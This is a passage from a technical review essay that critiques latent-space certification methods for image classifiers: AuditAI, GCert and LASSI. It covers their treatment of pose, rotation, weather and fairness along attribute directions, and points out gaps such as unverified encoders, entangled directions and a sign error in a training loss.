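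AuditAI also trained a different classifier for each column, using the same ε for training and testing. The appendix is more relevant to a user, who gets only one classifier. There, AuditAI trained a single classifier at ε = 1.0 and verified it at every range. The pose errors are 0.005, 0.20, 0.39, 0.51 and 0.56, close to those in the table, which suggests that the choice of training range matters little.

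The main argument for AuditAI is that it certifies wider changes than pixel balls do. The comparison, on ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes, varied the whole latent code rather than a named factor. According to the paper's introduction, AuditAI tolerated 25% larger pixel changes at a verified accuracy of 88%. But in the section on the ImageNet experiment, the gain is 20% at a verified *error* of 0.88, which means that only 12% of the images had a proof.

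### From one photograph's range to everybody's

A proof for one photograph covers pose codes within ε of that photograph's own code. The user needs a range that works for new photographs, so AuditAI merges the individual ranges. It takes the average of all the lower ends minus their standard deviation, and the average of all the upper ends plus their standard deviation. If the training photographs have pose codes with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sheet lists

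*from μ − ε − σ to μ + ε + σ.*

The user encodes a new photograph and checks whether its pose code falls in this range.

No proof supports the merged range. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it runs from −1.5 to 1.5, although each proof covers an interval only 1 wide. Even at ε = 0, where each proof covers only a single point, the formula gives a range from −1 to 1. The average also includes the photographs for which the proof failed.

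The guarantee is statistical. If the verified error is 0.20 and the new photographs come from the same source as the test set, the classifier will be right on at least about 80% of them, because a certified image is also correctly labelled. But the 20% without a proof may be concentrated in one kind of face. Suppose ε = 1, so that the sheet lists −2 to 2, and the codes follow a bell curve. About 27% of faces then have a pose code between 1 and 2 in absolute value. If all the failures were among them, about three in four of those faces would have no proof. Someone who installs the classifier at a door where people always enter side-on would be badly misled by a sheet that lists an error of 0.20 and a range that includes those people.

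The sheet could list the error separately for each part of the range. Or the user could run the verifier on each new photograph, since f_d is small and its bounds take little compute. This would show whether the answer is stable around that face, though a stable answer could still be wrong.

### What else the pose code moves

The paper names InterFaceGAN, SeFa and a third editing method as the sources of its face directions and shows a few example pictures, but it reports no measurement of what else changes along those directions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues list semantic alignment as a requirement for the latent space, and they acknowledge that AuditAI is only as interpretable as its generator.

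The pose test looks more promising than the expression test, since Shen and colleagues found pose almost unrelated to smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in Progressive GAN. AuditAI, however, uses StyleGAN trained on photographs in which smiling and gender are correlated, so the expression test is the bigger concern. Clouds also darken real scenes, so the cloud test must define whether a "cloud" range includes the dimming or holds brightness fixed.

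The paper also does not explain how the team got from directions to coordinates. An InterFaceGAN direction usually has a component in all 512 coordinates, whereas AuditAI's region varies a chosen set of them. If the pose direction is (0.8, 0.6) in two coordinates and the region is a ball in those coordinates, the ball also contains moves along (−0.6, 0.8), perpendicular to pose, and nobody has looked at what those moves do.

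AuditAI keeps the eyeglasses code fixed while the expression code varies, and it requires the label to stay the same throughout the box. Fixing the eyeglasses code keeps glasses out of the test only if no other code can add them, and StyleGAN's age direction adds them even though it is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. The table shows what could happen if the expression code also added glasses or changed gender. Every test starts from the portrait of an unsmiling man.

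| The expression code also | The classifier | Expression test | When the man really smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| draws glasses on his bare face | is always right | fails | right |
| makes the face more feminine | misses glasses on women | fails | right |
| makes the face more feminine | misses glasses on smiling men | passes | wrong |

In the top row, a model can pass only if it ignores the glasses, so an auditor who returned this model to its designer would be asking for a worse one. In the bottom row, the box contains no broadly smiling man, so the test does not detect the failure.

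The verified errors give some evidence about whether the pose codes leak information about glasses. If the pose codes carried no such information, f_d could ignore them, so its output would stay constant across the box and the verified error would equal the ordinary error at every ε. Training with L_spec encourages this solution, yet the verified error rose. Perhaps the classifier needed information in the pose codes, which would mean that pose and glasses are entangled, or perhaps training didn't find the solution. The second explanation is more likely, at least at the large ranges, because errors above 0.5 mean that training missed even the constant answer. Training f_d without the pose codes would settle the question in a few hours, since f_d doesn't need them if its accuracy holds up.

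### The encoder that the proof leaves out

A proof about a composed network f(G(z)) covers the images that G generates. AuditAI proves a property of f_d on a set of latent codes. The user runs f_d(e(x)), so the proof applies to a second photograph x′ only if e(x′) lies in the verified box. The box allows pose to vary, but e(x′) must match e(x) exactly in every other coordinate. With 512 coordinates and a trained encoder, this practically never happens.

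Skipping the image has the advantage that the proof covers the real photograph, because the centre of the box is that photograph's code. A generator would have replaced the photograph with an imperfect copy. Hanspal and Lomuscio give the same argument for their own later design.

But a turned head can cause an error through the encoder e. Suppose f_d predicts glasses whenever z₂ exceeds 0.5 and ignores the pose coordinate z₁. For a bare face with z₂ = 0.45, the verifier proves "no glasses" for every pose code. Then the person turns, a strand of hair crosses the temple, and the encoder returns z₂ = 0.55. The model now predicts glasses, although the proof is still correct. All of the model's sensitivity to pose was in e, which was not verified.

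Generated images have the same problem. When the picture G(z) goes back through the encoder, e(G(z)) equals z only if the encoder inverts the generator exactly. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured a related gap in their own system, which also verifies only the part of the network after the features. They decoded each latent counterexample into a picture and gave it to the full network. On celebrity faces, only 34% of the counterexamples still fooled it, against 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. A short search nearby then found a real failure for all of the faces and over 90% of the others. Their latent counterexamples were therefore useful starting points for finding real failures, but often did not fool the full network themselves. Bharadhwaj and colleagues have no comparable test for faces, and their encoder lacks the invertible layer that Hanspal and Lomuscio use to tie latent codes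 to features.

One could allow for encoder error by letting every coordinate move a little, in addition to the pose range, but this seems to make certification much harder. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all the coordinates of a 32-dimensional code vary together, the largest radius they could certify was 0.01, and they could do so for fewer than 10% of the queries.

AuditAI can't test an existing eyeglasses detector. The designer has to build the classifier on the generator's encoder and give the auditor access to its internals, which rules out most outside audits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up the separation between designer and auditor for this version.

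### Realism, and brightness in real pixels

The team tested how realistic the generated chest X-rays look. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a real and a generated X-ray side by side for two seconds and picked the real one, with 2,000 judgements for each range. They were right about half the time, which is chance level, up to ε = 1.0, and over 70% of the time from ε = 4.0. The paper's sensible rule is that the specification sheet should include only ranges with realistic images. The limit found for X-rays doesn't carry over to the face and tower generators, which the team didn't test this way.

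An entangled image can also look real, so the study doesn't support the semantic claim. In a more relevant second X-ray check, the team ran an existing pneumonia detector on generated images of pneumonia patients and got accuracies of 85%, 84%, 81% and 75% as ε rose from 0.5 to 2.0. They take this as a sign that the images are highly reliable. That is hard to judge without the detector's accuracy on real X-rays, but the ten-point drop suggests that some images no longer match their pneumonia label within this range of ε.

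Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested on tower images whether the certificates hold when software changes the brightness of the actual pixels. Of 1,000 images certified at ε = 0.5, an attack could still succeed on 96, compared with 85 at ε = 1.5. They conclude that the certification is robust and that the results hold under real pixel changes.

That reading is too generous. If the latent range contained the real brightness changes and the encoder placed them correctly, no certified image would break under them. Nearly one in ten does, even though brightness is the change it was certified against. By the verified errors in the table, about 990 of every 1,000 tower photographs are certified at ε = 0.5, and about 895 remain after removing those that can be attacked. At ε = 1.5, about 650 are certified and 595 remain.

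The 90% that survive might still be good news, but the paper doesn't report how often an attack could succeed on the uncertified images. The certificate would be a useful guide if that figure were 60%, but would give no information about brightness if it were 10%. The paper also doesn't give the range of pixel brightness. Tripling ε hardly helped, which is odd. The difference of 11 in 1,000 is within sampling error, and the two figures come from separately trained classifiers, but a brightness code that tracked real brightness should have done better.

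The count of 96 attackable images may be too high, which would favour AuditAI. AuditAI used CROWN-IBP to decide which images could be attacked, but CROWN-IBP can only prove that an image is safe; it can't demonstrate an attack. If AuditAI counted every image without a proof as attackable, then 96 is an upper limit and the other 904 have a real guarantee in pixel space. The latent guarantee would then add little to the pixel proof. Semantify-NN writes brightness as an exact layer, so a proof in pixel space was already available.

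### What became of the idea

AuditAI seems to have had little direct influence on verification. Hanspal and Lomuscio's design is the closest to AuditAI's, but they credit only Katz, Mirman and their colleagues with earlier architectures for verifying specifications in a latent space.

In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) proposes using the specification sheet for robots. Human auditors would watch a robot and mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or not, and the sheet would list the acceptable share for each task. This version includes the human judgement that AuditAI lacks, but it has no generator or proof, and Bharadhwaj admits that people can't supervise a robot's training for days on end.

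*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes a different route to proofs over internal codes and gives a good reason for them. Most points in pixel space aren't meaningful images, so attempts to verify a network there tend to fail without producing a useful counterexample. The paper defines boxes in a network's embedding space and checks statements about named concepts in a few seconds each. Its proofs leave out the layers that turn a photograph into an embedding, just as AuditAI's leave out its encoder.

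*Interpretable but Fragile?* addresses that omission more directly, for classifiers that first predict a list of concepts and then a label. It flips concepts at random, takes a vote, and certifies how many concepts can change without changing the result. The certificate therefore covers mistakes by the concept predictor, up to that number. An equivalent certificate for AuditAI would give the largest encoder error on a turned head for which the eyeglasses prediction is still guaranteed.

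## GCert: directions computed from the generator's Jacobian

GCert, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, verifies the generator together with the classifier and computes its latent directions from the generator's Jacobian. AuditAI took its directions from papers on image editing and did not include the generator in its proof. Yuan and colleagues also state the conditions a latent segment must meet for a proof over it to count as a proof about rotation, fog or closed eyes.

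### Two requirements for a segment

GCert certifies the composed network on a straight segment from z, the code of the original picture, to z + δv, where v is a vector for the change and δ sets its largest extent. In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues sort changes by how well a formula describes them. Pixel-value changes have a simple formula, and a verifier can represent the changed images exactly. Rotation and blur also have a formula, but a verifier has to enclose the resulting images in a larger set. Style transfer and "perceptual" changes, such as closing the eyes, have no formula. Yuan and colleagues mark this last group as never studied, although Mirman and colleagues had already certified head turns and moustaches. GCert treats all of these changes as latent segments.

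The picture may change in any way between the two ends of a segment, so GCert imposes two requirements. Continuity means that G(z) changes continuously as z moves. Independence means that moving from one end to the other produces only the expected change. The slides conclude that if both hold, the segment will "exclusively correspond to all mutated inputs" between the two pictures. Here "exclusively" is a claim of independence in the sense used for the window portraits, and "all" is a claim of coverage.

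A generator made of linear layers and ReLUs is already continuous, so in practice the first requirement limits how fast its output can change as the latent code changes. The slides express this as a bound on the size of the generator's Jacobian, which GCert also uses to compute the directions.

### The direction of largest pixel change

The Jacobian J has one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which its row's pixel value changes as its column's coordinate increases. A short step αv from z therefore changes the picture by about αJv.

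GCert follows *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, a 2021 image-editing method by Zhu, Feng and colleagues. They look for the unit vector v that makes Jv as large as possible, because a useful edit should visibly alter the image. This is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. Each later direction has the largest effect among vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the right singular vectors of J. SeFa does the same with a single weight matrix, whereas J describes the whole generator at one code.

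If faces vary in fewer ways than the code has coordinates, some directions should leave the picture alone. Zhu and colleagues found that none did, because JᵀJ had full rank in practice. They blame noise that affects only a few entries and split the matrix into two parts, JᵀJ = L + S, by minimizing

*‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁.*

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which favours an L with few active directions. The second is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, which favours an S that is mostly zero. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The singular vectors of L become the edit directions.

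The number of directions depends on λ. *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs* treats the rank of L as the number of attributes, but *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied λ and found that the rank kept falling until S accounted for more than half of the original matrix by size. If the generator had a definite number of factors, the rank should stay at that number over some range of λ. The 35 independent mutations that Yuan and colleagues report are therefore partly a result of the λ they chose.

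The calculation returns vectors without names, so a user has to name each one by eye, as with GANSpace and SeFa.

### A clean generator that comes out mixed

The slides justify the independence of different mutations by representing them as orthogonal directions. Singular vectors are orthogonal for any generator, so their orthogonality can't show that a direction changes only one factor.

A generator with two pixels is enough to see the problem. Its first coordinate is pure pose and its second is pure light. Turning the head by one unit brightens the first pixel by 1, because a cheek moves into it. Raising the light by one unit brightens both pixels by 1. With pixels as rows, the Jacobian is

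*J = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], so JᵀJ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]].*

The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ is 2.62, and its unit eigenvector is (0.53, 0.85). One step along this direction turns the head by 0.53 units and raises the light by 0.85. The second direction, (0.85, −0.53), turns the head by 0.85 units and lowers the light by 0.53. The generator's axes were perfectly disentangled, but each direction that the method computed to replace them changes both the head and the light.

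The method selects the mixture because turning the head and raising the light both brighten the first pixel, so doing them together gives the largest change. Singular vectors match the individual factors only if the factors' pixel effects are perpendicular, which is the condition in Simon and colleagues' theorem. The effects must also differ in size. If turning the head and raising the light changed the picture by the same amount, every direction would be equally good, so the choice would be arbitrary.

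The result also depends on the units of the latent code. Suppose one unit of the first coordinate now turns the head twice as far. The generator can still draw the same pictures, and each axis still changes only one factor, but the columns of J become (2, 0) and (1, 1). The leading direction becomes (0.85, 0.53), which turns the head by 1.70 units and raises the light by 0.53. The ratio of pose to light therefore rises from 0.62 to 3.2.

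The method may work better on real generators than on this one. Zhu and colleagues show convincing pictures of closing eyes and changing hair colour, and twelve students preferred their smile edits to those of GANSpace and SeFa in 56% of votes. But the students judged editing quality, so they could have preferred a smile edit that also brightened the face slightly.

### One point and a long segment

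Zhu and colleagues derive their direction from the generator's Jacobian at one latent code. The resulting first-order approximation is accurate for small steps, but the certificate covers a segment that may be long.

In the earlier example, the angle of a two-coordinate code gives the head angle, and its distance from the origin gives the hair length. At (1, 0), the head faces forward, and the direction (0, 1) only turns the head because it is tangent to the arc. But a straight line in that direction leaves the arc, so the hair gets longer as the head turns. The hair is 15% longer when the head has turned 30 degrees, 41% longer at 45 degrees, and twice as long at 60 degrees. The line never reaches 90 degrees. A segment between two views on the arc has the right picture at both ends, while this one is exactly right only at its start.

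Recomputing J every few degrees and certifying a chain of short segments would help. But the user would have to match the directions from one point to the next, because two singular vectors can swap order when their effects become similar in size.

Zhu and colleagues also reused directions across pictures. They applied a closing-eyes direction from one face to 10,000 faces with open eyes, then counted the eye pixels. The eyes closed in about 90% of them. If a certificate used a direction transferred this way, roughly one in ten segments named "closing eyes" would end with the eyes at least partly open.

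### Changing only the eyes

For local edits, GCert uses another step from the same method. Divide the picture into the eye region A and the rest, B, and compute a Jacobian for each from the corresponding rows of J. Let v be a direction that changes A, and let the columns of B₁ be the directions that noticeably change B. The corrected direction is

*p = v − B₁B₁ᵀv.*

This removes the part of v that would change the rest of the picture. Shen and colleagues use the same subtraction to keep gender fixed while editing age, but here the directions to remove come from pixels instead of a classifier.

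In StyleGAN2, the projection reduced the mean squared error in the rest of the picture by 29% when closing the eyes (from 0.0014 to 0.00099) and by 68% when closing the mouth (from 0.00063 to 0.00020). Some of the remaining change is deliberate. Zhu and colleagues note that a mouth can hardly open while the chin stays still, so they allow directions that affect B only slightly. They also found it hard to close one eye without the other.

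The code that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023 as *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* marks the eyes in a 256×256 portrait with a fixed rectangle, 20 pixels high and 115 wide. This relies on every face being in the same position. The rectangle also contains the bridge of the nose and, for some people, glasses. The projection therefore keeps a direction that closes the eyelids, but also directions that move the gaze, darken the eye make-up or thicken the frames.

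The projection therefore confines the change to one part of the picture, but not necessarily to one factor. It would not help isolate a head turn, which changes pixels everywhere.

### The continuity term

GCert adds a term to the generator's training to keep the pictures from changing too abruptly. The idea comes from *Rethinking conditional GAN training* (Ramasinghe, Farazi and colleagues, 2020), where the goal was for a straight path between codes to correspond to a shortest path between pictures, with distance measured pixel by pixel.

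The term draws two random codes z₁ and z₂ and picks a point z a fraction γ of the way between them. It then compares G(z) with a weighted mixture of the two end pictures. For the comparison to make sense, the mixture should be the blend (1 − γ)·G(z₁) + γ·G(z₂), which equals G(z₁) at the start and G(z₂) at the end. Equation 14 in the GCert paper has a minus sign instead, and so does the published code, which penalizes the mean square over all pixels of

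*γ·G(z₂) − (1 − γ)·G(z₁) − G(z).*

At γ = 0, z is z₁ and the expression equals −2·G(z₁), so the penalty is zero only if every pixel of the picture is zero. Halfway along, if a pixel is 0.6 at one end and 0.8 at the other, the penalty pulls it towards 0.1 instead of 0.7. Ramasinghe and colleagues have the same minus sign in their equation, so GCert probably inherited it.

With the minus sign, even a generator that blends its end pictures perfectly gets an average penalty of 4/3 times the mean squared pixel value. This pushes pixel values toward zero during training, which means grey pictures if pixels run from −1 to 1 and black ones if they run from 0 to 1. The discriminator counteracts this, since it would classify washed-out pictures as fake. The term may still partly serve its purpose, because pictures with less contrast also change less as z moves. It is unclear whether the generators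 in the experiments used exactly this line, since the code presents it as an example of how to train a conventional GAN. Anyone reusing it should change the sign.

Even with the sign corrected, there is a bigger problem. A blend of two rotated digits isn't a rotated digit. If a bright stroke moves from pixel 1 to pixel 5 in a row of five pixels, the true picture halfway along has a stroke of brightness 1 at pixel 3. The blend has two strokes of brightness 0.5, at pixels 1 and 5. The table sums the squared differences from the blend at that halfway point.

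| Picture halfway along | Pixels 1 to 5 | Squared difference from the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Double exposure | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| Stroke that has not moved yet | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Stroke that has moved correctly | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 |

The term was meant to prevent jumps, but it would give a smaller penalty to a generator that left the stroke in place until the midpoint and then made it jump than to one that moved it smoothly.

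If the stroke moves by less than a pixel, the blend matches the true intermediate picture, so the term is harmless between very similar pictures. But the code draws z₁ and z₂ independently from the whole latent space, so they usually decode to unrelated pictures, such as a 3 and a 7.

In the slides, Yuan and colleagues recommend adding pictures rotated by 30 degrees to the training data to certify rotations up to 30 degrees. They say the data need not cover the angles in between, because continuity accounts for them. But a continuous path from one picture to the other could pass through many shapes other than rotated digits. If the training pictures show only 0 and 30 degrees, nothing in them trains the discriminator to accept a digit at 15 degrees, and the continuity term favors an overlay of the two pictures.

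The published example avoids the problem by rotating each training picture by a random whole number of degrees, so the generator is trained on the angles in between. Any coverage of those angles then comes from the data.

### Rotated digits and the comparison with DeepG

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a direct rival to GCert for rotations of a flat picture, which have a formula. DeepG works on each pixel separately. The paper's running example is one pixel of a handwritten digit as the picture turns through up to 45 degrees. DeepG samples five angles φ, in radians, and fits the line 1.07 − 0.90φ below the sampled values. The line might rise above the true value between samples, so DeepG bounds how far it can do so, using a limit on how fast the pixel can change. The bound is 0.10, so DeepG lowers the line to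 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the pixel's value at every angle. The same procedure gives a line above.

The region between the lines contains every picture that the rotation formula produces. Each pixel may take any value between its lines, so the region also contains many pictures that no rotation produces, which makes the method incomplete.

Yuan and colleagues report that GCert's pixel bounds are about 40% tighter than DeepG's. For four networks that classify digits, the certified rotation tolerance ranged from 41 to 90 degrees. They conclude that convolutional layers, greater depth and training on altered pictures all make a classifier more robust. I'd treat these conclusions as suggestions because they rest on so few networks. The 90-degree figure also needs some care, because a 6 turned through 180 degrees is a 9, and it isn't obvious that "6" is still the right answer at 90 degrees.

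The 40% is hard to count as an advantage, because DeepG's bounds must contain every rotation of the actual picture, while GCert's need to contain only the images the generator produces. A generator that always produced the same picture would have bounds of zero width. One could make the comparison fair by rotating the actual digit through a thousand angles with the formula and counting how often its pixels fall outside GCert's bounds.

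Formula-based methods have also become much faster since 2023. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their tool, Super-DeepG, certified 98 of 100 digits for rotations up to 30 degrees either way, which is every digit the classifier got right without rotation. It took 0.40 seconds per picture, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. For small colour photographs and rotations up to 10 degrees, it certified 65 of 100, of which the classifier got 74 right without rotation. A user who wants a certificate for flat rotation no longer has much reason to train a generator first.

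### Complete for the segment, not for the rotation

GCert uses the exact segment method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, and Yuan and colleagues present the result as the first complete certification for such a wide range of changes with moderate computation. The claim holds for the segment if the composed network is piecewise linear.

The slides give a separate argument that the method is sound and complete for *rotation*, in which continuity and independence together make the segment equal to the set of rotated pictures. This argument has a gap, because both requirements concern only pictures that the generator produces.

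For example, take a digit x whose closest generated copy, x̂, has slightly thinner strokes. Assume the generator is otherwise perfect, so the segment rotates x̂ evenly from 0 to 30 degrees and changes nothing else. Continuity and independence both hold, but the segment contains no rotation of x. A classifier that misreads only thick-stroked digits at 15 degrees would get a complete, correct proof over the segment and still fail on the real picture.

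DeepG and GCert therefore give different guarantees:

| | DeepG | GCert |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the verifier considers | every rotation of the picture by the formula, and others | the pictures that the generator draws on one segment |
| Does a proof cover every rotation of the picture? | yes | only if the segment contains them all |
| Can the method fail to decide? | yes | no, given enough time and memory |
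| Does a failure point to a rotated picture? | not necessarily, since the region includes other pictures | only if nothing but the angle changes on the segment |

DeepG is sound but incomplete for the factor. GCert is sound and complete for the segment, but without coverage and independence it is neither sound nor complete for the factor. For a safety case, I think DeepG's guarantee is more useful wherever a formula exists. GCert's main contribution is to changes that DeepG can't handle.

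### Faces, rain and fog

For faces, Yuan and colleagues certified a network that decides whether two portraits show the same person. Here the verifier computes the share of the segment on which the answer stays the same, as ApproxLine does. That share is between 97.6% and 100% for the orientation direction and between 60.3% and 69.7% for the eyes. According to the slides, this means the network is more sensitive to changes around the eyes.

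That comparison depends on how long the two segments are. If the answer changes once, 65% of the way along the eye segment, cutting the segment in half would raise the share to 100%. A fair comparison would need a common scale, but degrees of head turn have no obvious equivalent for eyelids.

The correct answer may also change along the segment. Closing the eyes doesn't turn one person into another, but changing their shape or spacing might. According to the slides, local perceptual changes may alter key attributes. If the eye direction changes the person's identity, the network may be right to report two different people on the last third of the segment, and the low share would come from a flaw in the direction.

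Each weather style needs its own generator. Yuan and colleagues train these generators with cycle consistency, a technique for learning from two unmatched collections of pictures, such as clear and foggy roads. One network adds fog, another removes it, and the training penalizes any difference between the original picture and the final result. The first network can still learn to change more than the fog. For example, it could darken every car without penalty if the second network restored their original brightness.

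Software filters produced the foggy and rainy pictures, so each has an exact clear counterpart. Pairs of this kind guarantee independence in Shu and colleagues' theorem, so they seem worth using. The filters also limit what "rain" and "fog" mean. Real fog hides a distant car more than a near one, but a filter that receives only a flat photograph has no measurement of distance. GCert's certificates for driving images in rain and fog therefore apply to the filtered versions.

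Across all the experiments, Yuan and colleagues conclude that geometric changes are not a major concern, while artistic styles and weather filters more often change a network's answer. They link this to earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture. The conclusion may be true, but it has the same problem as the comparison of eyes and orientation, since there is no way to say how much fog equals 30 degrees of rotation.

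### Where independence was measured

Yuan and colleagues checked independence numerically only for geometric changes. Their published code finds the smallest rectangle that encloses the object, which gives its angle, size and position. If a "rotation" direction also enlarged the digit, the rectangle would grow, but it would not show thicker strokes or a 1 turning into a 7.

They left shearing out of part of this check, which is reasonable because shearing and rotation can't be independent in the sense that GCert requires. A small shear, which slides the top of a picture sideways relative to the bottom, is the sum of a rotation and a stretch along a diagonal. Shearing by 0.1 turns the picture by about 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, on average, so no direction could shear a digit without also rotating it.

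For perceptual changes, such as orientation and eyes, the evidence consists of example pictures. The numerical check therefore covers only changes that have exact formulas, while the changes that need a generator are judged by looking at a few faces. Re-scoring with attribute classifiers, as Shen and colleagues did, would have been easy to add. It wouldn't have been conclusive, but it could have revealed an orientation direction that also changed age or gender.

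### Changes that the training pictures lack

GCert can't certify a change that is absent from its generator's training data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this data determines which changes are available and how far each can go. They add missing changes to the data, as with the rotated digits, and advise using higher-resolution training images for finer perceptual changes.

This works when somebody has thought of the change and can photograph or simulate it. The user also has to notice when the segment goes beyond the range of the training pictures, because the verifier accepts any δ. If those pictures contain rotations up to 30 degrees and the user extends the segment to where 60 should be, the verifier will still return an answer about whatever the generator produces there.

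### Later uses of the same idea

*Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) applies the Jacobian calculation to diffusion models for picture editing. The leading singular vector again gives the largest immediate change in the picture, here at one denoising step. The method then separates the part of each region's Jacobian that is shared with other regions from the part specific to that region, and uses the specific part for local edits. The mixing problem remains because the vectors still follow the largest pixel change.

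*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) is more encouraging about long segments. It reports that the model's one-step estimate of the finished picture changes almost linearly with movement along such a vector, so doubling the step roughly doubles the change. If the whole generator behaved this way, a direction computed at one point would stay valid further along. But the result covers only the one-step estimate, and producing the finished picture takes further denoising. Both methods are for editing and provide no certification.

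*Interpretable but Fragile?* comes closer to the check that GCert lacks. Besides its certificates, it measures how often random moves in a generator's latent space flip named concepts in the picture. It certifies the latent moves and the concept flips separately, so it never ties a latent radius to a named concept. Counting these flips along GCert's eye segment would be a reasonable way to find out what else changes there.

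The clearest successor among the certification papers is by Yang and colleagues, who cite GCert and object to the amount of training data it needs for each change. They shift an image's embedding towards a text prompt in a plane defined by two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". They rotate the part of the embedding in that plane towards the second prompt and keep the perpendicular part fixed. The classifier picks the class whose text is most similar to the embedding, so a formula gives the exact points where the answer changes. In their example, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

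They describe the perpendicular part as carrying the semantics that are independent of the two prompts, so, like GCert, they infer independence from orthogonality. They define the strength of a concept in an image as the similarity between the concept's embedding and the image's. The concept "fried" may well have a component in the plane, since triangular dumplings are often samosas and samosas are fried. If its similarity is 0.3 to the plane's second axis and zero to the first, "fried" gains 0.3 for every unit that the image moves along the second axis. The switch to "samosa" might then be a response to frying as much as to shape. The method retrieves the real photographs whose embeddings are closest to the result, so a user could at least check whether the dumplings in those are fried.

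## Age, skin tone and face identity: certificates by random sampling along attribute directions

GCert's exact method handles one segment at a time and works only on piecewise-linear networks. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a vote over noisy copies of the input, has neither limit, so researchers have used it to certify large networks along several attribute directions at once. One use is to check whether a classifier is fair, in the sense that it would give a person the same answer if only their skin tone or age were different.

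### Similar people as a line in latent space

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly, which leaves open who counts as similar. Loan applicants can be compared by income and repayment history, but photographs have no such list of features. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use a generator instead. Their system, LASSI, treats two photographs as similar if their latent codes differ only along one attribute vector:

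*S(x) = { E(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε }.*

E(x) is the code of photograph x, a is the vector for a sensitive attribute such as pale skin, and ε is the largest permitted change. A regulator would choose the generator, the vector and ε. The intended rule is that "all people differing only in skin tone should receive the same classification".

Their generator is Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a network built from invertible steps. Its encoder gives each photograph a unique code, and its decoder recovers the photograph exactly from that code. The code has as many coordinates as the picture has pixel values, which is 12,288 for a 64×64 colour picture.

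### Two rounds of noise

A network R turns the code into 512 numbers, and a linear classifier C turns those into a label. During training, LASSI samples ten random points from S(x) and penalizes R for the largest distance between its output for x and its output for any of these points.

To compute the certificate, centre smoothing first draws 10,000 random values of t from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.65, runs R at each, and replaces R's output with the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. A theorem gives an upper bound d₁ on how far this centre can shift within S(x). Randomized smoothing of C, with noise added to the 512 numbers, then gives a radius d₂ within which the label can't change. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, every picture in S(x) gets the same label.

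Unlucky sampling can make either step fail, with a probability of at most 1% for the centre and 0.1% for the vote. The chance that at least one fails is therefore at most 1.1%, whether or not the two failures are related. Over 312 test faces, this allows for about three wrong certificates. In 150 runs, Peychev and colleagues compared each certified face with the two ends of its segment. They found one certified face with a different label at an end in each of eight runs, and none in the other 142.

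This design avoids both weaknesses of Wong and Kolter's lighting certificate. LASSI's first round of noise moves only along a, while their noise spread over 256 latent coordinates, and LASSI's guarantee holds for a new picture as the system would actually process it. If the new picture has the code E(x) + 0.3·a, its noisy copies lie on the same line as those of the original, because adding 0.3·a and then t·a is the same as adding (0.3 + t)·a.

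That argument holds only if E returns exactly E(x) + 0.3·a. Because Glow is invertible, E does this for pictures that Glow makes by moving along a. As in AuditAI, the guarantee doesn't cover a real photograph of a similar person with darker skin, because its code practically never lies exactly on the line through E(x) in direction a.

### Fairness at little cost in accuracy

The main tests use CelebA, with networks that detect smiles or earrings. The table shows results for the smile detector. "Certified" is the share of faces for which the whole segment provably gets one label. Both figures are percentages.

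| Attribute vector | Standard training: accuracy | Standard training: certified | LASSI: accuracy | LASSI: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 86.3 | 0.6 | 85.9 | 98.0 |
| Young | 86.3 | 38.2 | 86.3 | 98.8 |
| Blond hair | 86.3 | 3.4 | 86.4 | 94.7 |
| Heavy makeup | 86.3 | 0.4 | 85.6 | 91.3 |
| Pale skin, young and blond hair together | 86.2 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

The gain is smaller for larger pictures. At 128×128 pixels, LASSI certified 70.6% of faces along the "pale skin" vector, with large differences between runs. On FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, the vector was "Black" and the task was to predict whether a person is older than 30. LASSI certified 95.0% of faces with an accuracy of 72.0%, while standard training certified 5.7% with an accuracy of 69.0%. When the task was to predict which of nine age groups a person belongs to, LASSI certified 65.9%.

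The 0.6% for standard training mostly reflects missing proofs rather than severe discrimination. The ordinary smile detector gave the same label to the original face and both ends of the pale-skin segment for 78.4% of faces. For the other 21.6%, the label changed at one or both ends, either because the detector is biased or because the faces really stopped smiling.

If R and C behave roughly like a linear function, the loss of accuracy is small because the network has to ignore only one direction out of 12,288 to keep the score constant along a, and plenty of other directions still carry information about the smile. The network has therefore learned to ignore very little, and real differences in skin tone between photographs surely affect more than one direction of the code.

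### When the skin-tone vector also moves hair

By default, LASSI computes the attribute vector a as the difference between two average latent codes, the method Mirman and colleagues used for moustaches. The vector therefore also reflects other traits that are more common among pale celebrities in CelebA, perhaps blond hair or heavy makeup.

Suppose one unit of the vector lightens the skin s by 1 and the hair h by 0.5, and a classifier's score is

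*0.5·s − h.*

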